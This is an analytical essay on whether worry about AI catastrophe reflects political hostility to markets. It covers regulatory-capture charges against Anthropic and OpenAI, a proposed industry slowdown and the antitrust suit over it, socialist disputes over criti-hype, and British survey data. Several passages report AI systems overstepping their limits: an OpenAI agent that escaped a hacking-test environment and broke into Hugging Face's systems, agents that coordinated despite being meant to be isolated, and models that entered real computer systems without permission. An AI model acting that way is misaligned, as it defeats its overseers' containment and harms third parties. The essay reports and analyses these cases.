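Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025) reprints a passage in which Yandle lists what industry wants from regulators: protection from competition, from technological change and from losses. Large firms usually get protection from competition through a rule with a fixed cost. Suppose complying with a safety law costs any AI company $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, so it would pay less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. A startup with revenue of $10 million would pay half.

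The theory's main prediction fails for SB 53, the law that Sacks's charge was largely about. The startup is exempt, and a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, which is an annoyance but hardly a barrier to competition.

A weaker version of the charge holds up. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and more from any large competitor that has been less careful. Both a cynical company and a sincere one would want that advantage, the sincere one so that being careful didn't lose it customers. We therefore can't tell from the endorsement which kind of company Anthropic is.

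Other positions fit the theory better. Anthropic wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, which would hold back foreign competitors, although the company also gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled firms. Three weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, so Andreessen had some reason to suspect a cartel. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, in 2024, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them.

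After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, according to Kahn. Such pauses are expensive, and a company whose warnings were purely strategic should avoid them. They are only moderate evidence of sincerity, though, because a company whose software has just hacked another company has legal reasons to look careful.

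### The slowdown and the lawsuit

The theory's best case came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. A slowdown is literally protection from technological change, and competitors who agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly are behaving like a cartel.

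*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. Doing so would suggest that their warnings are sincere, but a sincere company might still refuse, because slowing down alone may only hand its customers to a less careful rival. Senior employees of several leading developers had described this problem in a joint statement in July, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Asking for an agreement therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere, since a would-be cartel would ask for one too.

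Instead of an approval system, Sacks prefers product liability, under which people sue a company for the harm its product does. Liability works well for ordinary harms but badly for enormous ones, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If one of its systems did $10 trillion of damage, the company could pay for less than a tenth of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the rest.

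The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. The scope matters because competitors could do little to exploit customers if they were only allowed to compare safety tests, but much more if they were allowed to agree on release dates.

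On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies had already made an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. Their case depends on whether the companies made an agreement, and chief executives who praise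 the same idea in public on the same day may have made one or may simply share an opinion.

A slowdown might not be profitable, either. The leading companies would save on training costs, but smaller companies and Chinese developers would have time to catch up unless the agreement somehow restrained them too.

The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, thinks the danger is real. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies decide how to keep it safe. Free-marketeers are also not the only people who suspect the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse but still proposed a way to hold safety talks. Some critics on the left suspect that frightening talk about a technology helps to sell it, an idea known as criti-hype.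 People can therefore believe both that the danger is real and that AI companies are exploiting it.

### Peter Thiel and world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and Palantir, fears that governments will gain from AI alarm, whereas Andreessen and Sacks fear that companies will. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and The Washington Post reported on recordings of them. Thiel argued that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government, which he linked to the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. He said the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel had once been an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

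Thiel treats technological catastrophe as a real danger but considers a worldwide tyranny worse or more likely. That is a legitimate comparison, and quite different from solution aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Someone could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and still refuse to live under a world state.

The comparison matters only if the remedy requires a world state, and most proposed remedies do not. SB 53, for example, requires some companies in California to publish documents. A worldwide halt to AI development would need far more intrusive enforcement, so Thiel's worry has some merit in that case. But governments already inspect one another's nuclear facilities under treaties without forming a single state, and Kahn points out that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

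### The critics' own interests

Yandle's model also applies to people who want fewer rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, an economist's account of working on regulation under several administrations, uses it to explain deregulation. A campaign for fast AI development has its sincere believers, who think that delay costs lives, and its investors, who would profit from the absence of rules. Andreessen is both a believer, who describes deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder", and an investor, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology startups. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast introducing Andreessen's essay, he and Casado, both partners in the firm, discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI.

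Andreessen's rule is that anyone paid a salary or a grant to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger. By the same reasoning, an investor who spreads reassurance is probably one too. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the charge that safety talk is a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want to speed AI up. The line is convenient for them, but that doesn't show that Sacks is wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't show that Clark is wrong.

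People who speak against their own interests are better witnesses. An employee who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about its products has less to gain from the warning than the company's chief executive does. An investor in AI safety startups who concluded that the danger was small would deserve more attention than an investor in chatbots who said the same. Such people can still be wrong, but money doesn't explain what they say.

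### The politics of the people who worry most

If dislike of markets drives the fear of AI, that dislike should be easy to find among the people who are most afraid. Many of them are rationalists or effective altruists, two communities that overlap. The rationalists formed around LessWrong, a website about clear thinking that Yudkowsky founded. Effective altruists try to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and many have settled on reducing AI risk.

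Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply to Chiang, surveyed 1,090 LessWrong readers in 2011 and asked them to choose a political label:

| Label | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 34.5% |
| Libertarian | 32.3% |
| Socialist | 26.6% |
| Conservative | 2.8% |
| Communist | 0.5% |

The questionnaire gave the Scandinavian countries as its example of socialism, so "social democratic" is probably a better name for that group. Later surveys of the site used that name. Nearly a third of the readers chose the label most friendly to markets, which would be surprising if the fear of AI came from hostility toward wealth.

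Effective altruists are further to the left. In their 2022 community survey, about 77 percent of respondents placed themselves on the left or center-left, about 3 percent on the right or center-right, and fewer than 10 percent called themselves libertarians. These results seem to fit the proxy claim better, but young graduates generally lean left, and people on the center-left may be content with markets. The movement has also relied on very rich donors. Andreessen himself complained about the wealthy people behind AI safety, including the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

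These figures show who joins a community, which is only indirect evidence of who worries about AI. In 2011, for example, more LessWrong readers picked an engineered pandemic than AI as the most likely great catastrophe. To test the proxy claim's first prediction, about opponents and supporters of markets, a survey would have to ask the same people about their economic views, their beliefs about AI and how worried they are. The community figures do rule out the crude version of the claim, that nobody who likes markets could be very afraid of AI.

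*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about their beliefs on AI but not their politics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

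The people who worried least tended to know the least about AI safety research. In the sample, 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

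That may be so, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. People's opinions barely changed after Field gave them a short text that included some vivid warnings.

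Field reports no question about party, markets or redistribution, so the survey cannot show whether politics explains any of the disagreement. The closest evidence is in the written comments. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, answered that the pressing danger is not an evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people look for rogue AI when they should look at slow harms to society such as rising inequality. The proxy claim is that hostility to big business feeds the fear of rogue AI, but in these two answers that hostility was a reason to dismiss the fear.

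## The dispute among socialists over whether AI risk is real

Critics of capitalism disagree about AI risk, and the American socialist magazine Jacobin has printed most of their positions. In its cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. Lovely thought the danger was real and that the pursuit of profit made it worse. By September 2026 the left was discussing the danger, but many of its writers called it bogus. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips urged them to look at the evidence again.

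There was some new evidence. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had been taking a test of hacking ability and pursued it so aggressively that it escaped the test environment. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems without permission, and that both paused some testing. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI would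 cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagreed that the July agent had rebelled. He told Stokel-Walker that it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. His description seems fair, and it fits instrumental convergence better than a rebellion would. The agent broke into somebody else's computers because this was useful for the test.

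### A warning that helps the seller

Phillips reports that the British socialist writer Richard Seymour responded to Coxon's posts by calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game. This suspicion is usually called criti-hype, a term that Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A warning that AI could wipe out humanity can work as an advertisement, because it implies that the product is very powerful, and investors pay for powerful products. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued this at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). According to Phillips, they treat talk of existential risk as a scam and AI as elaborate autocomplete, which pieces word patterns together without understanding them.

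Seymour soon gave a more careful version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but thinks their belief still helps the industry because it persuades conscientious people that they must build the dangerous technology before somebody worse does. This explains well why people who fear AI go on building it, but it has no bearing on whether they are right to fear it.

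Seymour's technical argument is that a language model is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it. It has no inner life and does not actively persist over time, so it has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may describe it as wanting something because the description predicts its behavior, but in his view such a "goal" is a name for a regularity and doesn't cause anything. He accuses people who believe AI is dangerous of forgetting this. They treat a goal that is only a description as if it could generate new goals, such as self-preservation and amassing resources.

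This objection, like Andreessen's point that AI is not alive, misses the argument for AI danger, which needs only a system that finds means to an end. A thermostat can't do that. It keeps sending the same signal if somebody disconnects the boiler, whereas OpenAI's agent found a way around an obstacle. Seymour's point about persistence is better, since a takeover would need a purpose that lasted across many tasks and copies of the system. The July incident doesn't show such a purpose. But Phillips notes that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, so it is no longer right to picture a single run of a single model.

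The idea that AI is only autocomplete has held up less well. Lovely recalls that Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, said in January 2022 that no model trained purely on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that example correctly. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. They also still made things up, as Bender and Hanna say. Philosophers can still debate whether these systems understand anything, but calling them "autocomplete" no longer helped people predict what they couldn't do.

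To examine whether fear sells AI, Lovely looked at who signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. Only one ran a publicly traded company, and nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed. But the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI laboratories, who had a product to sell, did sign. The change in Altman's public remarks is more telling. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, answering a similar question before the Senate, he left out extinction, and by November he expected "the best world ever". If he had thought talk of doom was good for business, he would have become gloomier as OpenAI approached profitability.

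Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discrimination by AI systems, told Lovely she suspected that if technology companies have to be the bad guys in some way, they would prefer the harm to be abstract and far off. That is easier to believe than a plot to promote fear of an apocalypse, but it explains only why a company might prefer one criticism to another.

### The boy who cried wolf

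Phillips grants that the suspicion looks reasonable at first. Silicon Valley had already oversold crypto, blockchain and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse. Other people had predicted disaster from overpopulation, the Y2K bug, runaway nanotechnology and black holes made by a particle collider. But Phillips points out that wolves do exist in the story of the boy who cried wolf. False alarms make the villagers less likely to respond when a wolf arrives, so they need to check the evidence each time, even when they are tired of doing so.

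An example with invented numbers shows why this is good advice. Suppose a wolf comes on 1 night in 20. The boy shouts on 90 percent of the nights with a wolf and 60 percent of the nights without one, so his shout multiplies the odds of a wolf by only 1.5, raising the chance from 5 percent to about 7 percent. Then a villager finds fresh tracks, which turn up on 80 percent of the nights with a wolf and 10 percent of the nights without one. The tracks multiply the odds by 8, raising the chance to about 39 percent. The boy's record makes his shouting nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the tracks.

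The record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence against AI risk than it looks. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000, so the lack of a disaster does not prove that the Y2K warning was unfounded. And nobody would survive a correct prediction of human extinction, so people can only ever observe such predictions failing.

As evidence, Phillips cites the July incident and testimony from sources that don't sell AI, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Bailey warned of a threat to banks' computer systems, which is much less serious than extinction. Phillips allows for this, arguing that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics of criti-hype admit, even if a reader finds extinction implausible.

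Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, reverses the fable and casts the technologists as the boy who cried wolf. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone. The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson had raised the same question, asking whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret lab and make a virus. The question is fair, and one answer appears in Seymour's own summary of the theory, in which an AI system gets control of money and hires people to do what it can't do itself. Money matters to the argument largely for this reason.

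Jones is less persuasive on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Jones takes this to be the mechanism behind Hubinger's estimate and says there is no evidence of it. By October 2026, when Jones was writing, AI systems were producing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. This was evidence of recursive self-improvement, although it was not a runaway process, since people still directed the work.

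### Present harms and the distraction argument

A socialist can believe that AI may one day be catastrophic and still prefer that the left talk about the harm it already does. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic says that people should worry about rogue agents, but he thinks the debate about them misses this present harm. In his most alarming example, from the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake.

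The example is good, but it makes present harm hard to separate from future catastrophe. A war between two nuclear powers could kill more people than anything else in Marcetic's article, and a software fault would have started this one.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes a more philosophical version of the distraction argument. It was written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for rights and accountability in the use of algorithms and is not a socialist organization, though many socialists reason in the same way. Its main target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. On this view, that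 would outweigh the good done by any hospital or civil rights case. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, objected in Aeon in 2021 that this way of counting can make terrible suffering among living people look trivial.

Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities in such calculations are opinions collected from experts, not measured frequencies like that of a coin landing heads. They suspect that the method favors dangers that can be explained by a short chain of causes. Longtermists give much less attention to longer chains, such as one in which human rights violations could weaken democracies and leave governments unable to cooperate against any threat. Loi and colleagues also argue that talk of superintelligence doesn't threaten AI companies' profits, because the companies can keep making money while the systems are under control, and profits would no longer matter if a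 loss of control wiped out humanity.

These are reasonable objections to longtermism, but fear of extinction doesn't depend on it. If the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years were 1 percent, less than a tenth of Hubinger's estimate, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people already alive would be 80 million. Someone who gave no weight to future generations would still want governments to act on that. A critic can reply that 1 percent is far too high, but that is a claim about AI rather than moral mathematics. The probability is subjective, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss the risk. The probability of nuclear war is subjective too, and few people on the left call disarmament a distraction.

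The claim about costs seemed more plausible in 2025 than a year later. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who publicly agreed with Coxon, announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban would cost the companies a great deal.

The argument also assumes that warnings about extinction take attention away from present harms rather than from sport or celebrity gossip. Researchers can test this by experiment. The grievance about money is better documented. Raji told Lovely that the people who worry about extinction have "way more money and power" than those who study existing harms. By one estimate, AI safety nonprofits and startups received $144 million in 2022. But companies had invested more than $600 billion in AI over three years, so both groups were very small compared with the industry they wanted to restrain. The two groups sometimes ask for the same thing. Timnit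 Gebru, a critic of the AI safety community who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper, wants better legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, as does GovAI, a safety think tank.

The distraction argument assumes that the most dangerous systems are far enough away that dealing with them can wait. Marcetic thinks AI isn't remotely close to superintelligence. In late 2026 it was hard to be so sure, because AI systems beat specialists at some tasks and failed at ordinary ones. Loi and colleagues' claim that highly capable models already need governing is easier to defend, because it holds whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty.

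### AI that works as intended

Some writers on the left have lost patience with debunking AI hype. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* treats "hype" as a technical complaint that a product can't do what its seller says, and argues that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems. It attributes the problems to the political projects that AI serves.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several suits against AI companies, develops the idea furthest. The title of his *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) refers to the extinction of liberal democracy. He calls literal human extinction "esoteric", like a lightning strike, and worries about what happens if AI works exactly as its makers intend.

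Butterick takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner the idea that a machine can have political effects because it works well. Winner's example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which was so productive and so expensive that growers without much capital couldn't compete. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick expects AI to affect office work in a similar way. He expects people who lose their wages to depend on cheap or free goods and services from AI companies, which he calls "goodies", and to take the companies' side against the government. A company can also attach conditions that a government can't. An American who insults the government still gets an unemployment check, because the Constitution protects free speech, but a company could cut off its critics.

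Butterick compares the outcome to the Gulf monarchies, where oil pays for housing and health care, taxes are low and citizens have little say in government. He admits that those countries were never democracies, so he turns to Venezuela, which was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s and later became a dictatorship. Norway is a harder case for him than he acknowledges. It was also a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one, with a public fund of more than $2 trillion. Butterick replies that Norway has high dropout and unemployment rates despite 50 years of careful planning. Those problems are real, but they haven't ended Norway's democracy, and the comparison suggests that who owns the wealth matters at least as much as how much there is.

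This position requires AI to be very good at people's jobs, which is in tension with Butterick's remark that AI has so far produced "middling results". He tries to reconcile the two by suggesting that executives will replace workers with software that only seems to do the work. Some will, but they should then lose customers to firms that kept their staff. The remark about middling results was out of date by late 2026, and his argument is stronger without it. But if AI is very capable, the medical assistant that canceled prescriptions becomes a problem for his argument again, because he simply assumes that AI systems will do what their owners intend.

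### Competition for profit

Lovely believes that AI could escape human control and that capitalism makes this more likely. The company that builds a powerful system first collects the profit, while everyone shares the risk. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying he doesn't think intentions particularly matter under such intense competition.

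One reason is that even an idealistic company needs capital. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders want profit mainly to attract funds, but the investors then press for it. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions, but they stayed after Google raised their pay.

Lovely's most dramatic example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had a legal duty to humanity and not to investors. The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered jobs to him and the entire staff, and most employees threatened to accept. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Later reporting found that the board had acted out of distrust of Altman and not over an immediate danger, so this isn't a clear case of profit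 defeating safety. But it shows how little a charter could restrain investors and employees with valuable shares.

Lovely's friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, much as Chiang had suggested. He answers in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that this is "not exactly reassuring", because a society that can't control its companies is poorly placed to control what they build.

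His view assumes that AI systems will act more and more on their own and may eventually overpower humanity. When he wrote, skeptics such as the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and Melanie Mitchell told him they had seen no convincing evidence of growing autonomy. By late 2026 companies were routinely using agents that worked alone or in large teams, so the assumption about autonomy had held up well. But a break-in at one company is only slight evidence that AI systems could overpower humanity.

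### Racing without profit

Lovely ends his article by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". A defender of markets can accept his account of the companies and still reject that phrase, because states also race each other. The Soviet Union had abolished private profit, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and kept a secret biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned one. A government that expected AI to decide the next war would have at least as much reason to skip a safety test as a company that expected AI to decide who wins a market. Lovely reports that the United States, China and Israel were developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's eagerness to adopt AI, which did not come from shareholder pressure, also contributed to the false alarm over the Chinese ship.

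Lovely addresses part of this as the "but China!" objection, that an American slowdown would only let China win. He cites interviews in which Chinese researchers put their own language models at least two to three years behind the best American ones. Chinese developers also relied heavily on reworking foreign research, he adds, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. Yudkowsky told him that it isn't in China's interest to commit suicide along with everybody else. The estimate of the gap is out of date, since the best Chinese models were only some months behind by late 2026. Yudkowsky's point is still a good reason to seek a treaty, if both governments believe in the danger.

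The example of the Soviet Union proves that a dangerous race can happen without profit, but profit may still make a difference to this one, which companies are running with private money and under pressure from investors. Two governments may also find it easier to stop than a dozen companies do, because they can sign a treaty, as the superpowers did over nuclear weapons, without worrying about an antitrust suit. So Lovely's claim that capitalism makes the danger worse still stands, but ending capitalism would not be enough to end the danger. A socialist government that took over its country's AI companies would still have to decide whether to race. Phillips proposes a less sweeping remedy, a combination of organized labor and state regulation, both of which are possible under capitalism.

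### Opposite estimates from similar politics

Seymour and Lovely distrust the same companies and have written for the same magazine, but Seymour thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy and Lovely thinks it could happen. Opposition to capitalism has evidently led some people to a low estimate of catastrophic AI risk and others to a high one. Socialists would recognize the reasons each group can give. Those who doubt the risk can argue that companies exaggerate it to sell their products, while those who take it seriously can argue that companies make unsafe products by cutting corners to beat their competitors.

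This counts against the proxy claim. If worry about AI systems gathering resources were really dislike of markets or wealth, Seymour should be especially worried. Yet he mentions the idea that an AI system would amass resources only as part of what he considers a fantasy. So dislike of markets isn't sufficient for the fear, and the earlier example of a free-market economist who expects superintelligence to kill everyone shows that it isn't necessary either.

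Politics seems to influence whom these writers blame. Nearly all of them blame AI companies, whether for overselling, neglecting present harms, taking over the work of government or racing one another. But their estimates of catastrophic risk depend much more on what they think AI can do than on their politics. A system that plans and acts for itself might overpower people, but one that only completes sentences couldn't, however greedy its owner.

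The proxy claim could still be true in a weaker form, in which opponents of capitalism worry more about AI on average and Seymour is an exception. A handful of essays can't settle that, because magazines don't choose writers for how typical their views are.

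## A British survey that measured economic ideology and views of AI

To find out whether opponents of capitalism worry more about AI on average, researchers have to ask a large sample about both. In *BSA 42*, the 42nd report in the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared people's views of AI with their scores on an economic left–right scale, which consists of statements about the rich, big business and the sharing of wealth. The scale measures economic views more directly than party support, which pollsters often ask about, because someone can choose a party for its line on immigration or crime and care little about redistribution.

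The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) collected the answers from its standing panel of British adults. It invited 5,650 people, and 3,513 took part between October 25 and November 24, 2024, nearly all of them online, according to its report *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* NatCen recruits the panel from random samples of the population, which makes the results more trustworthy than a web poll's, where anyone can volunteer. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills or minority ethnic backgrounds, and NatCen weighted the answers to match the adult population.

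### The five statements

NatCen's *Technical details* (2025) lists the statements in the left–right scale:

- The state should take some income from richer people and give it to poorer ones.
- "Big business benefits owners at the expense of workers."
- "Ordinary working people do not get their fair share of the nation's wealth."
- "There is one law for the rich and one for the poor."
- Management "will always try to get the better of employees" when it has the chance.

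People respond to each item on a five-point scale, from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. A person's score is the average of their responses, so 1 is the far left and 5 the far right. In NatCen's main 2024 survey, the items had a reliability of 0.83, on a measure that approaches 1 when people answer all the items consistently.

These statements suit the proxy claim well, because anyone who strongly agrees with all five plainly dislikes how wealth and business work. They are less good at measuring dislike of markets, which Kahan measures separately. A person could think competition is the best way to run an economy and still believe that bosses exploit their staff. Agreement also always counts as left-wing, so people who tend to agree with any statement will look further left than they are.

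Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of the sample with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each. These groups are defined relative to the rest of the sample, so if most of the country thinks there is one law for the rich and another for the poor, some people in the right-wing third will think so too.

### Left and right on eight uses of AI

The researchers asked people how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be and how concerned they were about it. Both questions had four possible answers, from "very" to "not at all". Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net benefit score from −3 to +3, where +3 means that a person finds the use very beneficial and not at all concerning. A person who finds a use both very beneficial and very concerning scores 0, as does a person who finds it neither.

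| Use of AI | Left-wing third | Right-wing third |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 |
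| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The right-wing third was at least as positive as the left-wing third about every use. But the gap averaged only about 0.3 points, and most of it came from welfare, policing and loans. Left and right disagreed about welfare and policing long before anyone proposed using AI in them. NatCen found that only 18 percent of adults had heard of AI in welfare assessments, the use with the widest gap. Most people were therefore judging an unfamiliar idea, and probably relied on their existing views about welfare. Someone on the left might picture a machine that wrongly cuts off a sick claimant, while someone on the right might picture one that catches cheats.

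Language models are a better test of the proxy claim because some of the richest companies in the world make them. If hostility to wealth made people fear AI, left and right should be far apart on ChatGPT. They were 0.1 points apart, and they did not differ at all on driverless cars, another product of big companies. (Roughly a quarter of each group has no score for language models, presumably because many of them had no opinion.)

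When the two sides differed, they disagreed more often about the dangers than the benefits. For example, 36 percent of the left-wing third and 35 percent of the right-wing third thought mental health chatbots would be beneficial, but 68 percent of the left and 59 percent of the right were concerned about them.

### What the left worried about

Sippy and colleagues also gave people a list of possible drawbacks for each use and let them choose as many as they liked. The left-wing third chose job losses more often every time the list included them:

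| Use of AI | Left-wing third worried about job losses | Right-wing third worried about job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic care assistants | 62% | 44% |
| Driverless cars | 60% | 47% |
| Welfare eligibility | 50% | 38% |
| Large language models | 48% | 37% |
| Mental health chatbots | 47% | 32% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 46% | 37% |
| Loan repayment | 46% | 37% |

The left was also more worried about mistakes and unfairness. In the left-wing third, 63 percent were concerned that police facial recognition could lead to false accusations, compared with 45 percent in the right-wing third. On welfare decisions, 23 percent of the left and 8 percent of the right were concerned about discrimination.

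This is roughly what cultural cognition would predict, but it only weakly supports the proxy claim. Someone who believes that management will always try to get the better of employees has an obvious reason to expect management to replace them with software. Even if that person is wrong about managers, the worry about jobs follows directly from a belief about the economy and isn't a proxy for another concern. The proxy claim is more interesting when the stated fear has no such connection with wealth, such as the fear of a machine that nobody can switch off.

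People on the left were 13 points more likely than people on the right to worry about what driverless cars would do to drivers' jobs, yet both groups disliked the cars equally. People on the right must have had other objections, and they were slightly less likely to think the cars would be faster or more efficient.

### How strong the link is

Left-wing people might be warier of AI because they are poorer or less used to computers. Sippy and colleagues therefore used a linear regression to estimate how the net benefit score changes with the left–right score among people alike in ethnicity, digital skills, income, age, education and position on a second political scale. Each point further right was associated with a net benefit score 0.32 points higher for welfare decisions, 0.23 for loans, 0.18 for facial recognition and 0.11 for language models. The 0.06-point rise for driverless cars was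 too small to distinguish from chance.

The ends of the scale are four points apart, so we would expect two otherwise similar people at opposite ends to differ by 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 in their scores for language models. That is less than half the distance between "fairly" and "very" concerned. For welfare decisions, the expected difference is 4 × 0.32 = 1.28, a little more than one such step. Having basic digital skills was associated with a 0.30 higher score for language models, equivalent to moving nearly three points to the right.

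Sippy and colleagues describe the strength of the left–right relationships as "relatively low". Together, all the characteristics in the regression account for about 4 percent of the variation in scores for language models, 9 percent for welfare decisions and 16 percent for facial recognition, where the second political scale had a much stronger link than the economic one. Chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the left–right differences, but knowing someone's economic views would barely help you guess what they think of ChatGPT.

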